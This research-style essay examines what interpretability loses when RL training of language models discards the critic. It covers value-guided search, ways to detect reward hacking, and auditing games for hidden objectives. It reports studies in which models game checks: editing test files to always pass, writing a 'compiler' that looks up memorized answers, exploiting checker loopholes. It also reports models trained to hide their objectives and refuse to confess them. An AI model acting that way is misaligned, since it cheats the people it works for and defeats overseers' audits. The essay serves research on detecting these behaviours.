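PPO-MCTS had already used the critic left over from PPO training to choose text one token at a time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues search in blocks of 4,096 tokens. The policy writes two versions of the next block, the value model scores both, and the policy continues from the better one. With a budget of 256 responses, 128 of these searches run in parallel. The final answer is then chosen by a vote that weights each finished response in proportion to its predicted value.

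The natural comparison is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer among the same number of ordinary responses. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of 30 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Size of policy | Responses per problem | One attempt | Majority vote | Value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 256 | 19.4 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
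| 7 billion | 128 | 38.2 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 49.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 |

More than half of the gain for the smallest policy came from the value-weighted vote. When the researchers sampled 256 ordinary responses from the policy and used the value model only to weight the votes, accuracy was 43.2 percent. Using it to guide the writing as well added 2.5 points. In a separate test, they chose the blocks at random but kept the weighted vote, and accuracy was lower at every budget. The value model's ratings of unfinished solutions are therefore useful, but its ratings of finished ones contributed at least as much to the gain.

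The value model doesn't need to be very precise for this search. A response has at most four blocks, so the model chooses only a few times, each time between two long stretches of reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell when the researchers used shorter blocks. One likely reason is that the model compares short passages less reliably, and its errors build up over more choices.

The researchers also chose the value model and the search settings by their results on AIME 2024, one of the four tests. That choice can't explain the search's lead over the majority vote, because with the smallest policy the lead was only 1 point on AIME 2024 and 7 to 8.5 points on the other three tests.

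The smaller gain for the 14-billion-parameter policy shows that a value model is specific to the policy it was trained on. Its labels came from the smallest model's continuations, so it predicts whether that model would finish the solution correctly. A larger policy can recover from positions where the small one fails. On AIME 2025, the search lowered the largest policy's accuracy from 67.0 to 59.6 percent. The value model still helped a version of the smallest policy trained further with PPO, so it can remain useful after some change in the policy.

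Wang, Zhou and colleagues estimate that the value model uses 0.024 percent as much computation as generating the text. This figure seems far too low. It counts the computation for only one token per block, but the value model is a separate network that has to process every token in a block before rating the block. For a value model as large as the policy, this takes about as many arithmetic operations as generating the text, although GPUs process existing text much faster than they generate new text. With the smallest policy, the search would therefore need almost twice as many operations as a majority vote over the same number of responses, less a small saving because guided responses were 12 percent shorter.

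Value-guided search also works for agents. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that answers hard questions by searching a collection of documents. The agent learned without a critic, from groups of attempts at each question. The researchers then fitted a 4-billion-parameter value model to the finished agent's rollouts, training it only at tokens the agent wrote and not at tokens from retrieved documents.

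For each search query, summary or answer, the agent wrote two candidates and kept the one with the higher value. Accuracy on the BrowseComp-Plus test rose from 59.6 percent with a single attempt to 70.4 percent with 17 such searches and a weighted vote. That gain includes the benefit of making many attempts, but the weighted vote also beat a plain majority vote over the same searches, which shows that the value model contributed. Running more searches also retrieved more of the relevant documents, although the value model was not trained to predict retrieval.

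*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) covers the case where the agent's value function is unavailable. A program turns several continuations into short descriptions, and a language model picks the most promising. This needs no training, but the language model's choice reflects what usually works, without direct information about what this particular agent can finish.

### Finding where a solution failed

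For diagnosis, a fitted value model is most useful for choosing which responses to examine. Researchers can use it to scan thousands of responses with little compute, then use sampling to check the few that look interesting.

When a response to a normally easy problem ends with a wrong answer, a researcher can look for the mistake by sampling 32 continuations from the middle of the response. The mistake came after that point if most of the continuations succeed, and before it if most fail. The researcher then repeats the test on the half that contains the mistake. Eight rounds, or 256 continuations in total, narrow a 4,000-token response to about 16 tokens. This search finds the drop in value when the value falls once and stays low, as in the solution that wrongly claimed $x = 0$ was the only answer. If the policy went wrong, recovered and went wrong again, the search finds only one of the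 mistakes.

Relying on the value model alone is riskier. In one example from Wang, Zhou and colleagues, a solution was based on a misreading of the problem and used the wrong equation, yet the value model gave it 0.337. Another solution, with visibly inconsistent counting, got 0.009. They take the first score as a sign that serious mistakes are hard to detect in otherwise coherent text. But the score might be accurate, if the policy notices the misreading and restarts about a third of the time. Thirty-two continuations would be enough to tell a value near 0.34 from one near zero.

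### Comparing checkpoints

Researchers can compare two checkpoints by fitting a value model to each, using the same prompts and prefixes but each checkpoint's own continuations. If the later checkpoint does better from the prompt alone but no better from half-finished solutions, training probably improved how it starts. Doing better from the same half-finished solutions means it has become better at completing them.

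*KARL* makes a simpler comparison, using 16 attempts per question before and after training. Of the questions that the starting model failed every time, the trained agent solved 37.2 percent at least once. Some of this is luck, because a model that solves a question 5 percent of the time fails all 16 attempts 44 percent of the time and would probably succeed at least once in a second batch. A second batch from the starting model would show how much of the 37.2 percent came from training. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole change, since the trained agent did worse on only 6.4 percent of the questions that the starting model always solved.

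Comparing checkpoints under two rewards can be even more useful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored a policy throughout training with both the grader that supplied its reward and a stronger panel of graders. The training reward rose with both a weak and a stronger training grader, which alone would have looked like progress. But with the weak training grader, about 39 percent of the newly credited points were undeserved at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. With the stronger training grader, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

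### Success that comes too easily

A third use is to find prompts on which the policy does surprisingly well. One can predict its success from an earlier checkpoint or from the text of the problem, then list the prompts where it does much better than predicted. With 1,000 prompts and 32 responses to each, luck alone would put one or two prompts more than three standard errors above the prediction. Any others that far above it may reflect real skill, a leaked answer or a faulty checker.

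*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a related method, TRACE, which looks for reward that arrives too early in a response. The researchers used RLOO to train models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in another, the checker accepted any negative number. The models learned to exploit these loopholes while writing reasoning that looked normal.

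TRACE cuts the reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer without reasoning further, and averages the reward at each cut. A model that solves the problem honestly usually needs most of its reasoning to get the reward, while one that copies a leaked answer can get it with almost none. TRACE flags responses that earn reward earlier than was typical for the model before reinforcement learning.

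Forcing an answer is essential here, and it makes the result different from value. A model that always cheats successfully and a model that always solves the problem both have a value of 1 from the first token, but they differ in how much of the reasoning they need. On math problems, TRACE's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was near a perfect 1, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. On coding problems, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a monitor that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. TRACE can still mistake an easy problem for a loophole, so a person has to look at what the flagged prompts have in common. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found the loopholes by grouping prompts by score and examining the text in each group.

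### One policy, many rewards

The reward in a value model's labels need not be the one that trained the policy. For any scoring rule $R$ that a program can apply to a response $y$ to prompt $x$, the frozen policy $\pi$ has a value function

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(x,y) \mid s\right].$$

A researcher can reuse the same 320,000 continuations for all of these rules, scoring them again for correctness, length, flattery or the number of semicolons, and training a new value model on each set of scores. The researcher can also choose new prompts, which wasn't possible when training the critic. For example, the agreeing and accurate policies had identical critics, but value models trained on their answers to questions from mistaken users, scored for accuracy, would differ.

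Every policy has a value function for every computable reward, including rewards unrelated to its training. How well a value model fits depends on how predictable the score is. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained some coding models with a faulty checker that also rewarded any program containing the word "else". A value model for "the program contains 'else'" might fit such a policy very well, but it might also fit an ordinary coding model well, because many normal programs contain the word. If the policy's programs contained "else" much more often after training than before, that would be better evidence that training had rewarded the word, but it still wouldn't establish the policy's goal.

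### When "tests pass" and "code is correct" separate

Coding provides a practical example. The usual reward is whether a program passes a set of tests, while the developer wants the program to be correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which these can come apart: a wrong program can pass, and a correct one can fail. Let $V_{\text{tests}}$ and $V_{\text{correct}}$ be the values for the two rewards. The rewards differ only in these two cases, so

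$$V_{\text{tests}} - V_{\text{correct}} = P(\text{pass, wrong}) - P(\text{fail, correct}).$$

Two errors of equal size can cancel and give a difference of zero, so it is worth fitting a separate value model to the outcome "passes but is wrong".

Suppose a researcher measures both values for a coding agent on three kinds of prompt and gets these invented results.

| Coding task | Value for "tests pass" | Value for "code is correct" |
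|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests that the agent cannot change | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tests that the agent can edit | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| A visible test that wrongly rejects correct code | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The first task can't distinguish between the two rewards. The agent scores much higher on "tests pass" in the second task and on "code is correct" in the third. Neither reward describes the agent's goal, because an agent that only pursued passing tests would also satisfy the faulty test if it knew how, and one that only pursued correct code would not edit the tests. Both value models could still predict these rates perfectly.

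*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured both rewards in a real policy. The models had to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, and could edit both the solution file and the test file. GRPO rewarded passing the test and correct formatting, while the researchers checked the arithmetic separately. Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to cheat, and the others improved at the actual task.

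Before reinforcement learning, the researchers then fine-tuned models on worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which showed cheating. After this, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed the test with a wrong solution in 85 percent of its sampled responses. Its average value over prompts must therefore have been at least 0.85 for "test passes" and at most 0.15 for "solution is correct". During training, the reward for passing the test rose while the reward for a correct solution fell sharply.

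This policy is clearly better at passing the test than at doing the task, but the two values don't explain why. It may pursue passing tests by any available means, or it may have a narrower habit, since nearly all its cheating consisted of making the test always return "True". A 3-billion-parameter model that had not seen the worked examples cheated differently, by changing the target number to match an expression it could compute. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught both a particular way to cheat and a tendency to cheat. Some of the cheating carried over to other coding benchmarks, which suggests that the policy learned more than a trick for one file.

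A lack of skill can produce the same pattern. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

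Zhao and colleagues treat any such gap as reward hacking, reasoning that a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an agent that tried to meet the specification and failed to make the features work together would show the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with lack of skill being part of the cause. Intent is harder to doubt in other cases, such as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests.

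Researchers could distinguish a habit from the pursuit of passing tests by changing which actions earn the reward. They could tell the *Countdown-Code* policy that the grader uses its own copy of the test, so editing the test file no longer helps, but still let the policy change the target number. A policy that pursued passing tests and understood the new rule should stop editing the file and either change the target or solve the problem. If it kept editing the file and failed, its value for "test passes" would drop sharply, and the earlier high value would have come from a habit that happened to earn the reward.

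## What does interpretability lose when there is no critic to inspect?

Without a critic, researchers lose a low-compute estimate of expected reward at every token during the policy's training. They can recover most of this information by sampling if they still have the model, the scoring rule and the tasks. No published study seems to have shown that a critic helps find a language model's hidden goals, and auditors have found such goals without one.

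### A labeled number at every token

A critic's output can be read as expected reward only because the critic was trained to predict it, so the output of a value model fitted after the training run can be read the same way. A developer who trains without a critic doesn't get this prediction from the training run and has to fit a value model later to obtain it.

A critic's predictions are also less dependable than they look. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trained a critic on math, where its final predictions were well calibrated, and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The policy answered only 3.1 percent of them correctly, and the critic's calibration error was 0.665. With so few correct answers, an error that large has to come from overestimates, so the critic's predictions must have averaged about 0.7. The critic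 still rated correct answers above wrong ones 73 percent of the time, so its predictions could have been used to compare answers but were useless as probabilities.

Within math, the meaning of the critic's output changes as the response goes on. Li and colleagues, who froze a PPO critic and used it as a reward, also tested it on the beginnings of 1,024 solutions. After 256 tokens, it separated solutions that would succeed from those that would fail with an AUC of 0.958. Among attempts at the same problem, however, its AUC was near chance after 256 tokens and reached 0.84 only at 4,096. Early on, the critic mostly measured problem difficulty, which a group average also measures.

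Researchers can estimate value at later points in a response with fresh continuations, a fitted value model or a probe. Choi and colleagues report also decoding value from the hidden states of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than those in most critic studies. Researchers can also train the policy to state its confidence. A model trained this way with GRPO had an AUC of 0.854 on a set of very hard math problems, close to the PPO critic's 0.881, but its calibration error was 0.174, compared with the critic's 0.061. The model gives only one number for a finished answer, so researchers can't use that number to see where in the response the chance of success changed.

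### A history of what training came to expect

A critic saved at several stages of training would show which prompts and phrases it predicted would earn reward at each stage. The closest example is in the same study by Li and colleagues, who saved nine critic checkpoints from one math run and used each to score responses from ten stages of the policy.

Much of the change was in the critic itself. Its explained variance rose from −32 to about 0.55. On a fixed set of responses, graded by the same answer check, an early checkpoint gave overlapping values to correct and incorrect answers, while a later one moved the values toward 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The critic's scale also shifted. The cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across checkpoints, although a probability can't exceed 1. If such a critic valued flattery at 0.5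 one month and 0.7 the next, the rise would be weak evidence that training had come to favor flattery more.

Storing the critic's predictions would take little space. At two bytes per prediction, the predictions for 1,024 responses of 4,000 tokens each take up about 8 megabytes per training step. But if the critic has been discarded, a record of its predictions exists only if someone logged them.

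In one respect, updates are easier to explain after training without a critic. To explain why PPO made a token more likely at step 300, a researcher needs the critic's predictions from that step, but with GRPO they can recompute every advantage from the logged rewards.

### A trained direction inside the policy

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic in RLHF is often a value head on the policy's own network. The head's weights then define a direction in the policy's hidden states that training has tied to reward. A researcher could start from that direction and look for the words or internal features that move the hidden state along it. When the critic is a separate network, as in InstructGPT, the policy has no value head to provide such a direction, so interpretability doesn't lose one when the critic is removed.

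Evidence that the direction would be useful comes mostly from other kinds of networks. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, searched PPO game agents for directions that behave like value, and had some success in the late layers of the critic network. Nadaf applied the final weights of two language reward models to their earlier layers to see where the preference for one answer over another appears. The gap between the two answers reached half its final size after 90 to 93 percent of the layers in Skywork, depending on the type of question, and after 64 to 78 percent in ArmoRM.

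A value head probably has the same weakness, because training fits its weights to the last layer's output. It would show where the prediction ends up but little about how the network reached it. Probes and contrasts between hidden states, like the contrast Jiang and colleagues used to find their value axis, can be applied at any layer and don't need a critic. Since the policy doesn't use the value head's output to choose tokens, there is no particular reason to expect the head's direction to be the one that drives behavior, and interpretability loses little without it.

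### An alarm for unexpected reward

Suppose a coding agent passes a set of hard tests 5 percent of the time, then discovers that it can edit the tests. If the critic predicted a reward of 0.05 and the agent now gets a reward of 1, the prediction error is 0.95. In principle, a developer could watch for such errors and catch reward hacking when it starts.

Every honest success on these tasks produces the same error as a success from edited tests. In a batch of 1,024 attempts, about 51 would succeed honestly, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the agent edits the tests in 5 attempts, the extra successes are too few to distinguish from chance. If it does so in 20, the total is almost three standard deviations too high, which is worth investigating. But comparing the total with the average of past success rates would show the same excess without a critic, and neither method can distinguish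 test editing from a real improvement in skill.

Once the critic has learned that editing the tests earns reward, the surprise disappears, and the predicted value should instead jump at the command that edits the file. That jump would show where the hack happens, which a group average can't do. Published studies of either signal in a language model are hard to find.

Even a perfect critic's predictions would not reveal some reward hacks. In an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model uses a table to replace each of six digits with two others, and the checker tests only the last two of the resulting twelve. A model that works out the last pair and makes up the rest earns the same reward as one that does the whole task, so an accurate critic would predict the same reward for both.

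Researchers are developing other warnings that need no critic:

- *SimHack* (2026) uses a few earlier training runs to predict when hacking will take over a new one, meaning the first step at which at least half of the responses hack. Its median error was 11.3 percent, or about 23 steps for a takeover at step 200.
- Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the main directions of the weight updates change much more in runs with hacking than in clean runs. Keeping updates within the directions of a clean run delayed the hacking.
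- *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a detector on the hidden states of one model that hacks and one that doesn't, then applies it to models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

These methods need either examples of hacking or a clean run for comparison. An alarm based on surprise would need neither, so it might catch a hack that nobody had thought of. That is a good reason to test it, using success rates as the baseline.

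### What developers still have

Three sources of evidence survive when there is no critic.

| Source | What it shows | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates per prompt | When the policy began to earn reward on a task | A log that keeps every group |
| The reward code or reward model | What training paid for | Access to the original version |
| Fresh samples from saved checkpoints | Value at any point in a response, at any saved stage | The weights, the scoring rule and tasks that can run again |

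Success rates require no extra computation, but small groups make them noisy. Suppose a prompt gets at most one correct answer out of eight early in training and at least seven out of eight later. If the true success rate had stayed at 50 percent, chance would produce this pattern in about one of every 800 prompts. In a training set of 17,000 such prompts, about 20 would show the jump even if the policy had not changed.

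Loopholes in a checker can be hard to spot by reading its code. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) proposes a way to expose them. An optimizer called GEPA rewrites the model's prompt, instead of its weights, to increase the reward. A trick that raises the reward should then appear in the prompt as a written instruction. One of the test environments rewards sycophancy toward trusting users but not toward skeptical ones. The paper deliberately uses hacks that a model can carry out without step-by-step reasoning. According to the paper, prompts should be easier to interpret than the reasoning text for such hacks. The method may therefore reveal less about hacks that take many steps.

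Sampling from saved checkpoints gives the best estimates of how the policy's success rate changed during training. With ten checkpoints, 500 prompts and 32 responses per prompt at each checkpoint, this takes 160,000 responses. Unlike a critic's history, these samples measure what the policy could do at each stage. But the tasks must still be available. Developers can restart a coding task from a saved copy of its files, but they can't repeat a past conversation with a live user.

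### How much was the critic worth?

One reason to think the loss is minor is that critics were rarely used for interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists 13 techniques for studying how language models work internally, from probes to activation steering, and reading a critic is not among them. Developers who cared about the critic's contents could have kept it, but mostly didn't. The reward is also a more direct source for what training favored. The critic may be the wrong place to look for the policy's goals, since Langosco and colleagues found that their agent ran past a wall to which its critic assigned high value.

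*Human preferences as RL critic values*, a LessWrong post, makes the boldest argument on the other side. It suggests that human preferences may largely come from a critic-like system in the brain, and that an AI built the same way would be easier to align. A developer could prompt the system to think about human flourishing, then strengthen the connections from the concepts this activates to the critic. Because the system would pursue what its critic valued, researchers could learn its goals by reading the critic.

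A commenter objected that critics and preferences can differ even in people. Heroin would strongly excite a person's reward system, yet most people don't seek it out. The commenter attributes that preference to the learned behavior of the "actor", the brain's counterpart to the policy. The author agreed in part, replying that the critic is in charge "minus generalization errors". This is a large exception for someone auditing a model, because a hidden goal may be a generalization error. The proposal also assumes that the critic rates possible outcomes before the system acts, which happens in a PPO-trained language model only if someone adds a search method such as PPO-MCTS.

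A more practical argument, which fits today's models better, is that sampling is a good substitute for a critic on math problems but takes far more compute for agents. If a task takes three hours, running 256 continuations from its midpoint takes 384 hours of agent time and gives an estimate only at that point. A critic gives a rough estimate at every token in one pass. Critics have also returned for long tasks, as with SAO. On these tasks, outsiders lack a critic that the developer may have, and no substitute that needs little compute has an established record.

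### Finding hidden goals without a critic

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a goal that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. In the best-known game, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), the model's goal was to exploit the biases of reward models. The researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and conceal why. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

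Access to the training data mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) gave the same game to AI agents with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used the game while developing the agents, so these rates may be too optimistic.

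Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace strange behavior to the training documents that caused it. The paper tests a tool meant to work without those documents. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. An auditor using this tool without access to the training data found the model's hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so auditors have to check them against other evidence.

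Finding a model's odd behaviors is easier than finding the objective behind them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B using direct preference optimization, which has no critic. After they trained it to hide its objective, two prompting tricks almost never worked, though they had sometimes exposed the original. But a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into simpler features, found one feature that became active when the model exploited several unrelated biases. The team did not test whether an auditor could have worked out the objective from that feature.

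In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried another approach on the same rebuilt model. They used hundreds of models with known behaviors to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned to do. The model described 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and 2 without it. Its descriptions never included trying to please reward models.

*AuditBench* provides the widest comparison of tools. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or loyalty to Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues used example conversations or documents to train the behaviors into the models, then trained the models not to confess to them. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

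| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering hidden states toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Forcing the opening words of answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

Shenoy and colleagues report 59 percent for their add-on and 53 percent for the next-best tool, but the lead would be only one point against the 58.0 percent in the table. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool in *AuditBench* beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

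Good evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right answer. On a model that secretly hard-coded answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A critic's predictions might likewise contain a clear clue that the auditor fails to use.

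Investigators in these audits found some hidden goals without a critic. We can't tell from the audits whether a critic would have helped, because none of the investigators' tools was a critic. *AuditBench* couldn't have tested this, since its models learned their behaviors without reinforcement learning and never had a critic.

### A matched experiment

A better test would train pairs of models toward the same hidden objective, one model in each pair with PPO and a critic, the other with GRPO. Both would start from the same weights and use the same prompts, the same number of responses and the same reward for the hidden behavior. Training should stop when both models show the behavior equally often, because a stronger habit is easier to find. Both would then go through the same training not to confess the objective.

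AI investigators who don't know the objective would examine the PPO model under five conditions:

- ordinary chat alone;
- chat and the model's own critic, which they can run on any text;
- chat and a value model fitted after training;
- chat and the reward function;
- chat and a critic from an unrelated model, as a decoy.

Auditors would examine the GRPO model with chat alone and with a fitted value model. Comparing their results on the PPO model with and without its critic would isolate the effect of access to the critic. Comparing the two models under chat alone would show whether the training method itself makes a goal easier to find.

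The number of models matters more than the number of audits. Suppose investigators succeed about 40 percent of the time, and the critic's true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 16 audits per condition, chance adds a standard deviation of about 17 points to the difference measured on one model, for a combined standard deviation of about 26. Averaged over 56 PPO models, the difference has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a true effect of 10 points would be detected about 80 percent of the time. With 14 models, the effect would have to be about 20 points to be detected as often. The full design with 56 pairs takes 6,272 audits, in which the investigators would write about 157 million tokens if each audit used 25,000, as in *AuditBench*.

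If the reward function helps as much as the critic, the critic was probably only a stand-in for the reward. If the fitted value model works as well as the critic, developers can train without a critic and fit a value model later if an audit needs one. A critic that helps more than both would contain information from training that is hard to recover afterward, so developers would have a reason to save it. If the decoy helps too, the benefit came from having another tool to prompt new ideas.

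The most informative pairs of objectives would be like those of the agreeing and accurate policies, whose critics can differ only if training separates the two goals. Even a little separation may matter. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. The experiment could separate the two goals in 0, 2 or 10 percent of the training prompts. At each percentage, investigators would try to identify the policy's goal, once with the critic and once with only the logged responses and rewards. If they do no better with the critic at any percentage, it has added no information about the goal beyond what is in the logs.
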